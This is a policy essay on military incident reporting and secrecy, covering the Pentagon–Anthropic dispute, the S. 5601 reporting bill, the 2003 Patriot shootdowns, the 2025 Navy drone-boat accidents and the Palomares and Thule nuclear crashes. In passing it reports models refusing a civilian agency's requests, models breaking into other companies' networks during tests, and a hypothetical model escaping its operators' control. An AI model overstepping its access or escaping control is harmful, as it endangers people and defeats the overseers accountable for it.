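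The Pentagon held that the law and military commanders should set the limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department, and gave the company three days to agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In early March Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply chain risk, which allowed the department to exclude its products from defence contracts.

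The government's case at first relied on the claim that Anthropic kept a back door into its deployed models, but the government later dropped that claim. In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority, unlike Lin, was applying a law that it read as not requiring hostile intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send out updates.

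This reasoning makes safety reporting harder. A company that can inspect and update its model on a classified network can more easily find and fix faults, but the same access gives the Pentagon grounds to treat the company as a risk. A supplier that wants to keep its contracts may therefore prefer to have less access.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian agency, found that Claude refused some of its requests. Lin noted that the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked to fix the problem after learning of it. According to Steptoe, the appeals court counted refusals at one agency as evidence that Claude might refuse during a military operation, which the department said could cost lives. The court also relied on evidence that Anthropic had called a potential operation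 a breach of its terms, although Amodei had said publicly that the company never objected to particular operations.

There is a similar disagreement over OpenAI's contract. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the released papers include a clause asking for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this language and that the final contract omits it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. If the Pentagon records refusals as faults and a company regards some of them as safeguards that worked, their incident counts will differ.

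On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was fast-tracking its move to other suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a news story reposted by Freedom Bunker. He objected that the company's terms barred weapons development and battlefield management, a broader complaint than the two restrictions Anthropic describes. He also said that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities".

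### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want to write reporting duties into law. On 29 September 2026 they introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which drew attention in October after *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described it. Banks presents the bill mainly as protection against spies and thieves. Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails".

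The bill covers companies that hold or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a further condition: the company must have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. A defence contractor that builds its product on someone else's frontier model could therefore be covered too. The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days after enactment to issue regulations with these deadlines:

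| What happens | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An acute national security risk, such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Company to Pentagon | 72 hours after discovery |
| A material vulnerability or worrying model behaviour | Company to Pentagon | Seven days after finding that the issue is material |
| Routine information on security practices | Company to Pentagon | With any bid, then certified at least every 90 days |
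| The Pentagon receives notice of an acute risk | Secretary of Defense to the armed services committees | Seven days |

The routine information covers who can access the weights, how the company vets staff and whether its models have evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. Certification means confirming that everything submitted is still accurate and complete, so a company could not file one report and never update it. The seven-day limit is looser because it starts only when the company discovers that a problem is material, and a reluctant company could spend weeks deciding whether it is.

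Apart from the notice to Congress, the mandatory reports go from companies to the Pentagon. The Pentagon would give companies voluntary guidance on reducing insider threats, but neither Vincent nor The Vanguard USA describes any duty on it to tell a company how its model failed in military use. This weakens the bill where secrecy is greatest, because a company cannot report within seven days a fault it has no way to discover. Anthropic, for example, could not have discovered a wrong label on Claude Gov unless someone told it. The bill would work better for faults that a company finds in its own tests or civilian service and that might also affect the Pentagon's copy.

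The department-wide programme in H.R. 8800 could collect some of the missing reports from military users, but the House text does not guarantee that the company would also receive them. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June was weaker than the Senate bill because it proposed only voluntary guidance on insider threats. The Senate sent S. 5601 to its Armed Services Committee. Like H.R. 8800, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its new members take office.

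### Where civil incident laws stop

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. However, the Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. A hospital's system would therefore remain under the Act even if an army used a version of the same model in an exempt system. Because the exemption covers systems while the reporting duty falls on makers of models, it may be unclear whether a company with European customers must report a fault that appears in both systems. Regulators would have difficulty enforcing a duty to report an incident on a classified American network.

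California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a "catastrophic risk", but the law's definition of that term excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". Harm from a lawful military operation that went badly wrong would therefore not normally count as harm from a catastrophic risk.

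Another category covers a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and the federal exclusion does not apply to it. A developer might therefore have to report a military model that escaped its operators' control and killed someone. But the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract, and a secrecy clause could create such a conflict. Federal restrictions on classified information would in any case override a state reporting rule.

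New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow the California law closely, and it appears to contain the same exclusion for lawful federal activity. Neither state's officials could expect to hear about the mislabelled ambulance. The strike would be a targeting error by people who trusted a model's answer, not a loss of control in the ordinary sense, and the company might never learn of it.

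### Publicly known incidents

The government had good reason to mention failures in the litigation over Anthropic, but the litigation appears to have produced no documented case of a commercial model failing on a classified network. The refusals at the CDC were not such a case. Lin recorded that Anthropic's government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the argument over restrictions. This is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because those customers held the logs and had no known duty to share them.

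Anthropic may know little about how the military uses its models. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report from March that US Central Command used them in its bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". When a Bloomberg journalist asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used them in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. His answer is not evidence that Claude was used, but it means that Anthropic could not rule this out from its own records. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during testing, but these break-ins happened outside the Pentagon's classified networks.

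## Failures of automated weapons: the Patriot shootings of 2003 and the Navy drone-boat tests of 2025

The record of failures is fuller for automated weapons that predate frontier models. The best-documented cases involve Patriot, an American air defence system whose radar and computer track objects in the sky, classify them and guide interceptor missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A third battery mistakenly tracked a US F-16, which attacked the battery's radar in response, as Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported. Patriot's computer followed fixed rules and did not learn from data as modern AI does, but its crews, like the drone operator in the ambulance example, had very little time to accept or reject a machine's label.

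### How the Tornado became a missile

The Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the Royal Air Force (RAF) inquiry, describes the shooting. As the pilot began his descent, the aircraft's flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals and could have destroyed the battery. The Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge to identify it and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

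US Central Command, which ran the war, stated in its own report that the crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks when they fired at a range of 25 km, according to FlightGlobal. The battery had successfully engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before, which probably strengthened the crew's trust in the computer.

The crew broke no rules. Their main job was to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles, but they were also allowed to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. The RAF's board of inquiry therefore examined why the rules and equipment had led them to fire by mistake. It found eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery.

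One factor was the Patriot software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which were very broad because the designers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq, even though a battery might then fail to recognise a missile that Iraq had acquired in secret.

The crew's training also contributed, because it had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the specific threats from Iraq. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if it had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

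The board also listed "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Although the crew launched the missile themselves, the result was what the Pentagon's later Directive 3000.09 calls an unintended engagement.

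Identification equipment should have prevented the mistake. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems answer a radio challenge with a code. Coalition aircraft over Iraq used an unencrypted version, Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted version, Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely caused by a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, perhaps because it lacked a direct link to its headquarters. The board held that the missing codes made the accident more likely. But if the power failure had completely disabled the Tornado's IFF, it would not have answered a Mode 1 challenge either.

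The coalition had a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but it helped only crews who knew about the failure. The return routes did not account for the Patriot batteries' locations or the range of their missiles.

### The American review

The Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board, which gives independent advice to the Secretary of Defense, to review Patriot's performance. A task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004. In January 2005, the board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005) still listed the final report as awaiting approval for release. The Defense Science Board (2005) published a summary that month with three pages of main text, but the complete report remained classified.

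The task force judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, which made up nearly one in five of the targets counted in the summary.

According to the task force, Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The task force was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. It also found that different air defence systems shared too little data, which left a battery "very much alone", and that Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit the war. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the crews faced nine enemy missiles among about 41,000 coalition flights, a ratio the task force put at 4,000 to 1.

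At that ratio, even a small error rate is dangerous. If the computer mistook one friendly flight in every thousand for a missile, it would report about 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every label would fire mostly at friendly aircraft. The true error rate is not public. The task force noted that about 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare failures could cause a shooting.

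The task force recommended giving operators more control. That change alone would not have helped the Tornado much, because an operator with one minute and no other source of information has little basis for overruling the computer. The recommendations to repair Mode 4 and share more data between systems are just as important, because they would give the operator other information to check the computer's label against.

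The American and British summaries complement each other:

| | British summary, May 2004 | US summary, January 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents covered | The Tornado only | All three |
| Classification software | Criteria too broad for the threat from Iraq | Software and displays a poor match for the war |
| Identification equipment | Probable power failure in the Tornado; no Mode 1 codes at the battery | Mode 4 performed poorly, but no failure rates given |
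| Crew | About a minute to decide; no focus on false alarms in training | Trained to trust the software |
| Unpublished | The full inquiry report | The complete report, which is classified |

The American summary contains very little about the F/A-18, whose pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The summary indicates that the Patriot system classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile, but does not explain why or state how much time the crew had. A reader of the two summaries would therefore learn far more about the British deaths than about White's.

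### What Britain learned

Britain's board of inquiry knew more than the ministry published. It worked in parallel with the US Army's investigations, and the two sides shared information openly. The RAF investigators read witness statements from American and British personnel. They also had the Tornado's data recorder and wreckage, which the Americans would have needed to understand what the aircraft was doing. Sharing may have been easier because each side needed the other's evidence. The board judged that Patriot's classification criteria were too broad, so it presumably knew them in more detail than the public summary gives.

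The board recommended that the US Board of Officers and the US Safety Board, which appear to correspond to the two kinds of inquiry, each receive a full copy of its report. It also wanted British liaison officers at US Central Command to follow up on the American response. The ministry published only five of the board's 12 recommendations, along with three that a senior commander added. The summary describes the recommendations as "currently being implemented" but does not reveal what the Americans had changed.

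The *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Select Committee on Public Accounts shows that the inquiry took 12 months, even with cooperation. The investigators had to wait for the defence technology company QinetiQ to study the Tornado's IFF, and they had difficulty getting American technical data in a format that British systems could use. The ministry then took another two months to inform the next of kin before it published. On 14 May 2004, the defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that the summary was available. Caplin (2004) attributed the shooting to a misidentification by a battery that was following its rules, and listed the failure of the Tornado's IFF as one of the contributory factors.

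The gaps had other causes besides secrecy. The Ministry of Defence wrote such summaries for readers without technical knowledge, as its *Military aircraft accident summary* explains. The airmen's families also asked the ministry not to release further details, according to its *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams killed*.

Britain had access to the evidence on its own loss, but not necessarily to the evidence on the other two incidents. The published papers do not show whether British officials read the complete American report. They might have learned from it whether the errors that killed the Tornado's crew also contributed to White's death.

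### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

The Navy faced much less pressure to explain its 2025 accidents with autonomous boats, which killed nobody and involved no ally. On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention.

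DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* made the accident public on 1 July, relying on unnamed sources and a statement from the Navy command involved. The command's spokesperson said a preliminary investigation indicated that the boat had received an "inadvertent command". The participants had held a safety stand-down, a pause in work to review safety, and were adding new procedures. The spokesperson did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent the command, and the Navy would not confirm the boat's type.

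In July, a software glitch stalled a drone boat during another test off California. While officials were trying to fix the glitch, a second boat hit the stalled one, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, made the two boats. Reuters revealed the collision on 20 August using leaked videos, which it checked against the terrain, the boat's design and the identification "GARC-096". GARC stands for Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, BlackSea's boat.

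The full Reuters story, carried by TRT World as *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China, is reportedly encountering*, cites an unnamed person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate software meant to control them. Two other sources said the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of the control software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents. L3Harris declined to discuss the contract but defended the safety of its product. A Pentagon spokesperson called the tests part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

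The pause suggests that officials had doubts about the software, but it does not prove that L3Harris caused either accident. Reuters also reported that the Navy office buying the boats was under review after a series of setbacks. The office's leader had lost his job two months earlier, after the Navy's inspector general upheld a complaint against him, but Reuters did not link this to the tests.

The preliminary investigation in June is the Navy's only publicly known inquiry into the two accidents. If the Navy held a fuller one, it does not appear to have published the findings. The facts about the collision therefore became public through a leak, and those about the capsizing through anonymous sources and an official statement.

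Public databases of AI failures now depend on this press coverage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* records the capsizing and qualifies most of its claims with "reportedly". The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an entry generated automatically by the organisation's AI monitor, attributes both accidents to software glitches and omits the human error that Reuters' source also mentioned. Researchers who count military AI failures from such databases will repeat these mistakes and miss every incident that nobody leaked.

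In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice, a control program made by the defence company Anduril, stopped during a test because they had not followed their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Military personnel spent the night towing them to shore. The Wall Street Journal published the story in November after seeing the Navy's routine follow-up report. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes a warning from four sailors of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software's configuration.

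The Navy said it had handled that exercise safely. Anduril admitted that "we do fail … a lot", but argued that reporters had picked a few incidents out of thousands of tests a year, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Frequent failure is normal in testing, so the number of accidents alone doesn't show that a company is careless. The sailors' warning deserves more weight because they were present and were writing for colleagues who could act on it.

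### Whether secrecy protected weaknesses or delayed repairs

Secrecy was easier to justify for Patriot than for the drone boats. An enemy who knew the classification criteria could design a missile to fly outside them, or send cheap decoys that met them and drew expensive interceptors. Details of Mode 4 were also sensitive because it was encrypted, and the National Security Agency, which protects American codes, briefed the task force on its security. However, the two governments published the general faults without revealing these details, and there is no public evidence that an enemy benefited. The general findings could probably have come out before January 2005.

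It is harder to show that secrecy delayed the repair of Mode 4. The people responsible for the equipment already knew it failed in exercises, so the fault persisted because fixing it was not a high enough priority. A replacement, Mode 5, was in development by February 2004, when the task force heard a briefing on it. Earlier publicity might have brought more money or urgency, but the public record is not enough to test this.

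Secrecy may have done more harm to people outside the American programme. If RAF planners had known before the war how poorly Mode 4 had performed in American exercises, they would have had good reason to route aircraft away from Patriot batteries. They might also have required each crew to test its IFF after take-off, which the RAF recommended only after the Tornado was lost. The published papers do not show what the planners knew.

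The Navy had announced in advance that it would test small unmanned vessels in the area, and it did not publicly claim that the drone-boat accidents were classified. It may have wanted to keep China from learning that the boats' communications were unreliable, since a rival could try to jam a weak link. That could justify withholding technical details, but it hardly justifies refusing to name the type of boat or to say whether a person had caused the accident.

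The leaks do not seem to have prompted the known corrective steps. The June stand-down came before DefenseScoop's article, and officials had paused the L3Harris contract before Reuters reported the collision. The stand-down did not prevent another accident weeks later. If Reuters' source was right that similar communication failures contributed to both accidents, the Navy had either not found the fault or not fixed it everywhere. The sailors' warning in May concerned another company's software, so sharing it might have made other teams more cautious, even if it did not reveal the fault that caused the later accidents.

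The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, finished a classified report on the Navy's robotic systems in March 2025, before these accidents. The report was marked "NOFORN", which bars release to foreigners, including allies. The public version, GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), appeared 15 months later, although preparing it took only from March to June 2026. It criticises leadership turnover and a system that makes drones compete with traditional ships for money, neither of which is an obvious military secret. Classification kept this criticism from allies and the public, but the Navy had the classified version throughout and had accepted its recommendations. Although the Navy reorganised its drone buying in 2025, it had still not fully carried out the recommendations by June 2026, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Recommends Navy Improve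 Drone Development Via Reorganization, Iterative Approach*.

The boats have since moved into wider use. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) reports that American forces used a Saronic boat in an attack at the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas in July, days before the Navy drove a GARC loaded with explosives into a decommissioned ship. Seck's *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (2026) reports that a medium-sized drone boat was on its first deployment by late October. These successes suggest that the boats have become more reliable, but hitting a stationary ship doesn't test whether they can avoid a moving friendly vessel.

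The Navy's drone-boat unit also went to Poland in 2026 to play the attacker in an exercise with NATO navies. Like the RAF crews who flew near Patriot batteries in 2003, the allied sailors depended partly for their safety on an American system whose faults they could not inspect. The Navy has not said publicly whether it told them what caused the accidents in California.

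## Public disclosure of nuclear weapons accidents

A nuclear bomber crash is much harder to conceal than a drone-boat collision, especially if it happens in another country. But the United States generally refuses to say whether nuclear weapons are present at a given place, a policy known as "neither confirm nor deny". The official reasons are to deny enemies useful information, strengthen deterrence and protect the weapons from saboteurs and terrorists.

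In the 1960s the US Air Force kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times, so that a surprise attack could not destroy the whole fleet on the ground. Two of these bombers crashed on the territory of friendly states, near Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland. Both crashes forced officials to admit that the planes had been carrying nuclear weapons.

### Palomares, 1966

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 bomber collided with the tanker aircraft refuelling it above the Spanish coast. Seven of the eleven crew members died, and four hydrogen bombs fell from the B-52. One landed fairly intact near the village of Palomares and another sank in the Mediterranean. When the other two hit the ground, the conventional explosives meant to start their nuclear reaction went off without causing one and scattered plutonium over farmland. Plutonium dust is dangerous mainly when inhaled, so the villagers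 needed to know immediately what had fallen.

The Spanish government knew about the Palomares accident within hours. The Uranium Film Festival's interview *60 years ago in Palomares* says that a Spanish Navy helicopter raised the alarm and that the American ambassador told Madrid about the four bombs the same day. That afternoon an American officer phoned Earl Wilson, head of the US information service in Madrid, to report a "broken arrow", the code for an accident with nuclear weapons. Wilson described the call in an oral history published by ADST, an association that records the memories of American diplomats.

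Neither government told the public. André del Amo, a reporter for United Press International, reached Palomares two days after the crash and revealed that nuclear weapons were involved and that people were using Geiger counters. His report appeared in major newspapers the next day, 20 January.

Even then, officials avoided the subject. Francisco Franco, Spain's dictator, did not want his people to know that nuclear-armed aircraft flew over the country, and his government asked the Americans to avoid mentioning the nuclear aspect. While the Navy searched for the fourth bomb, Air Force press officers had to tell journalists that "the thing that is not a bomb" was still missing, according to Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013), an article on a once-secret State Department history of the two crashes.

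The search for the Palomares bomb took about 80 days and involved 33 naval vessels and 3,000 people. A small submarine found the bomb at a depth of about 2,500 feet, and the Navy raised it on 7 April. The military let reporters photograph it the next day, in what the New York Times called the first public display of an American nuclear weapon, according to the University of Chicago's *Remembering the Palomares H-bomb Incident* (2016).

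*U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), a critical commentary by the Center for Defense Information, a research group run by retired officers, includes the Pentagon's summary of the accident. According to the summary, the Americans shipped away about 1,400 tons of "slightly contaminated" soil and vegetation while Spanish representatives monitored the work. The clean-up was incomplete. In 2006 a Spanish research centre found radioactive snails in the area, and parts of the town were still fenced off a decade later. In October 2015 the United States signed a statement of intent to help Spain finish the clean-up.

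Franco's government was secretive about the accident, but it refused to let nuclear-armed aircraft cross Spain again, calling such flights "out of the question" for the foreseeable future. A private warning had given the government enough information to change its policy, while people living beside the contaminated fields had to learn about the accident from a reporter.

### Thule, 1968

On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out on a B-52 that was keeping watch over Thule Air Base in Greenland, which housed part of the American early-warning system for missile attack. If the base lost contact with headquarters, the bomber's crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. Smoke filled the cabin and the power failed, so the crew of seven bailed out, and one of them died. The empty aircraft crashed on the sea ice about seven and a half miles from the base, and the conventional explosives in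 all four of its hydrogen bombs went off, scattering radioactive debris.

The Pentagon announced the crash the next day. It confirmed that the aircraft had carried nuclear weapons and said that they were unarmed, so there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. This disclosure was much faster than at Palomares. By then the department had an instruction on public information after nuclear accidents. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear accident and incident public affairs guidance* dates that instruction to August 1967. The instruction may explain the faster disclosure, though a bomber burning near a base with a thousand Danish residents would have been hard to hide anyway.

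The announcement put the Danish government in a difficult position because Denmark governed Greenland and did not allow nuclear weapons there. The State Department's *Editorial Note* to its published records of the crisis describes the events of 22 January. The American ambassador in Copenhagen, Katherine White, warned Washington that the repercussions could be severe. Within hours, the Danish foreign minister, Tabor, stated that there were no nuclear weapons in Greenland and that Denmark assumed no American aircraft carried them over the island. Two hours later, Prime Minister Krag said there could be no such flights. Both men added that an American aircraft might have to land in Greenland in an emergency.

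Denmark then pressed for more openness. Its ambassador in Washington, Rønne, asked for a small amount of public information every day to stop speculation at home. According to State Department records, he wanted a statement explaining the "non-nuclear purpose" of B-52 flights in Greenland before and after the crash. American officials could hardly say that of the bomber that crashed, because it was carrying four hydrogen bombs. They drafted two press statements for release on 27 January, but Denmark found the shorter one inadequate and State Department officials withheld it. By 16 February the two governments had agreed on a joint statement, which Giller (1968) attached to *B-52 Crash at Thule Air Base, Greenland*, a secret report for the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that built the bombs.

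The two sides also made a "gentleman's agreement" that the United States would clean up the site. The National Security Archive's *United States and Greenland* (2025), a collection of declassified documents, quotes a Danish official who urged the Americans not to "dump your garbage in someone else's doorway". Over four months, crews removed about 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and wreckage. The Pentagon says that an unknown amount of contamination escaped but that later environmental readings were normal.

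The Americans did not recover everything. They searched under water for a missing weapon component without publicly explaining what they were looking for. The component was probably a piece of uranium from one bomb's second stage, about the size of a marshal's baton. Decades later a BBC story suggested that a whole bomb had gone missing, and in January 2009 the Danish foreign minister commissioned a study after the matter came up in parliament. Christensen (2009) concluded that all four bombs had broken up and that nobody had been looking for an intact one. The American archivists who published the State Department history found his case convincing. A passage about the search is still deleted from that history, and such gaps make it easier to suspect something worse than the truth.

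### Denmark's earlier consent

The Danish denials of 1968 were misleading. In November 1957 the American ambassador had asked Prime Minister H. C. Hansen whether Denmark wished to know if the United States decided to place nuclear weapons in Greenland. Hansen did not mention Denmark's ban on such weapons, and wrote a secret letter that referred to the possibility of storing supplies there. A Danish government report in 1995 concluded that he had given tacit consent, according to the Nuclear Information Project's *Denmark's Thulegate*. American officials took this as consent. Documents released by the National Security Archive show that the State Department believed the United States could do "almost anything, literally" that it wanted in Greenland.

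Krag's statement surprised American officials, who thought they had permission for the flights. Four months of negotiations produced a new secret agreement, which kept Greenland free of nuclear weapons in peacetime but allowed them in a defence emergency. Washington tried to restore its overflight and storage rights but had to accept that both required "prior consultations". Denmark then repeated its ban in public while the United States declined to comment. The arrangement gave Danish ministers real control over future flights and let them avoid telling voters about the past.

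On 29 June 1995, the Danish foreign minister, Niels Helveg Petersen, said that there had been no nuclear weapons in Greenland. CPH Post's *Broken Arrow meets Erin Brockovich in Thulegate* (2016) reports that he reversed himself two weeks later and disclosed that the United States had kept around 50 at Thule.

Nuclear Information Project's *U.S. Letter to the Danish Government* describes a letter that Petersen had received from the US government. In it, the United States admitted past deployments, said there had been none since the summer of 1965, and warned that it would "neither confirm nor deny" the contents if they became public. Denmark disclosed the details anyway, and somebody leaked the letter. When the Pentagon later released a history of its nuclear deployments, it deleted every reference to Greenland, as Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Deployments Disclosed* notes. By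 then Denmark, Russia and newspaper readers already knew about the deployments, so the policy no longer kept them secret.

Denmark also asked a new research institute to study the whole period from 1945 to 1968. Its two-volume report, published in 1997, contained 614 pages of analysis and 102 documents. The institute was satisfied with its access to Danish archives but had no special access to American ones.

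### When officials must confirm an accident

The armed forces sort nuclear accidents by type of hazard, not by mishap class. The Navy's 1978 definitions, reprinted by the Center for Defense Information, use five code words:

| Code word | Event |
|---|---|
| NUCFLASH | An accidental or unauthorised event with a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war with the Soviet Union |
| BROKEN ARROW | Any other possible detonation; burning or non-nuclear explosion of a weapon; contamination; theft or loss; actual or implied danger to the public |
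| BENT SPEAR | A significant nuclear weapon incident that falls short of the two categories above |
| DULL SWORD | A less significant nuclear weapon incident |
| FADED GIANT | An accident with a naval reactor or similar device |

These labels determine which officials hear about an event. They do not measure how close a bomb came to exploding. The term Broken Arrow covers both a weapon without its nuclear core that is dropped harmlessly into the ocean and a hydrogen bomb that nearly detonates.

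Separate rules govern what the public hears. Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Guidance for Nuclear Weapon and Radiological Material Incidents* (2023) tells staff to give the neither-confirm-nor-deny answer even when a weapon's location "is thought to be known or obvious". It then sets out exceptions for accidents:

| Circumstances | Who decides | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The public "is, or may be, in danger" from radiation or from the weapon in some other way | The general or admiral commanding the response at the site | Must confirm that weapons or radioactive material are present |
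| Confirmation or denial would reduce or prevent widespread public alarm | The same commander | May confirm or deny that weapons are present |
| The accident is overseas | The Pentagon's head of public affairs or the regional military commander | May confirm in the interest of public safety, if the foreign government agrees |

In the first case, safety overrides secrecy almost completely. Possible danger is enough, so the commander does not need proof that radiation has escaped. He also does not need permission from Washington and can inform the Pentagon's press office afterwards. This makes sense because a crash has already revealed the aircraft's location, so confirmation gives an enemy little, while people nearby may need to leave or stay indoors.

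The second exception has become weaker. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Exceptions to the "No Comment" Rule on Nuclear Weapons* (2015), the previous version required staff to confirm or deny the presence of weapons after an accident inside the United States when this would prevent widespread alarm. Since 2023, the commander has been able to choose whether to do so. This makes it easier to protect a secret when nobody is in danger, but also to say nothing while rumours spread.

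The host government can block a public statement about an accident abroad. The instruction separately requires officials to notify "public authorities" if the public may be in danger, and does not require the host's consent for this. If an accident like Palomares happened under these rules, Spain could probably still keep the bombs out of official announcements, but the Americans would have to warn the Spanish authorities. The commander's duty to confirm could also be read as applying abroad, because the 2023 text does not limit it to the United States, but the specific clause on overseas accidents would more likely prevail.

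None of these exceptions covers rival governments. The US–Soviet agreement of 1971 governs warnings to Moscow. The duty to confirm does not cover the cause of an accident or how well the bomb's safety devices worked, so a commander could tell residents everything the instruction requires without revealing that the weapon had almost exploded.

### The Pentagon's list of 32 accidents

The Pentagon published its first list of nuclear weapons accidents, with 17 entries, in 1968, according to *How Many Broken Arrows?* (2014) by Maggelet and Oskins, two retired Air Force nuclear weapons technicians. In September 1980, a repairman at a missile silo in Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket that punctured a Titan II missile's fuel tank. The fuel exploded more than eight hours later, killing one airman and throwing the warhead out of the silo. Researchers from the Pentagon and the Department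 of Energy then searched the services' records, and in 1981 the government published an expanded list, with summaries of 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980.

The summaries run from a few lines to a few paragraphs and usually give the date, the aircraft or missile, what happened to the weapon and whether radioactive material escaped. Some are candid. In 1957 a bomb fell through the closed doors of a bomber near Albuquerque, New Mexico, and left a crater 25 feet wide. In 1958 a bomber accidentally dropped another on South Carolina, where its conventional explosives injured several people. Neither bomb had its nuclear core installed. According to the introduction, no American weapon has ever accidentally caused even a partial nuclear explosion, and only the Palomares and Thule accidents spread nuclear material widely.

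According to the same introduction, the list names no overseas site except Palomares and Thule because of "diplomatic considerations". A 1956 crash into a bomb store therefore appears only as an accident at an "overseas base". The entry for the spring of 1968 reads "Details remain classified". The Center for Defense Information thought it probably referred to the loss of the submarine USS Scorpion with 99 men. The researchers considered the list complete but conceded that an early accident might have gone unreported, because the services had followed different rules.

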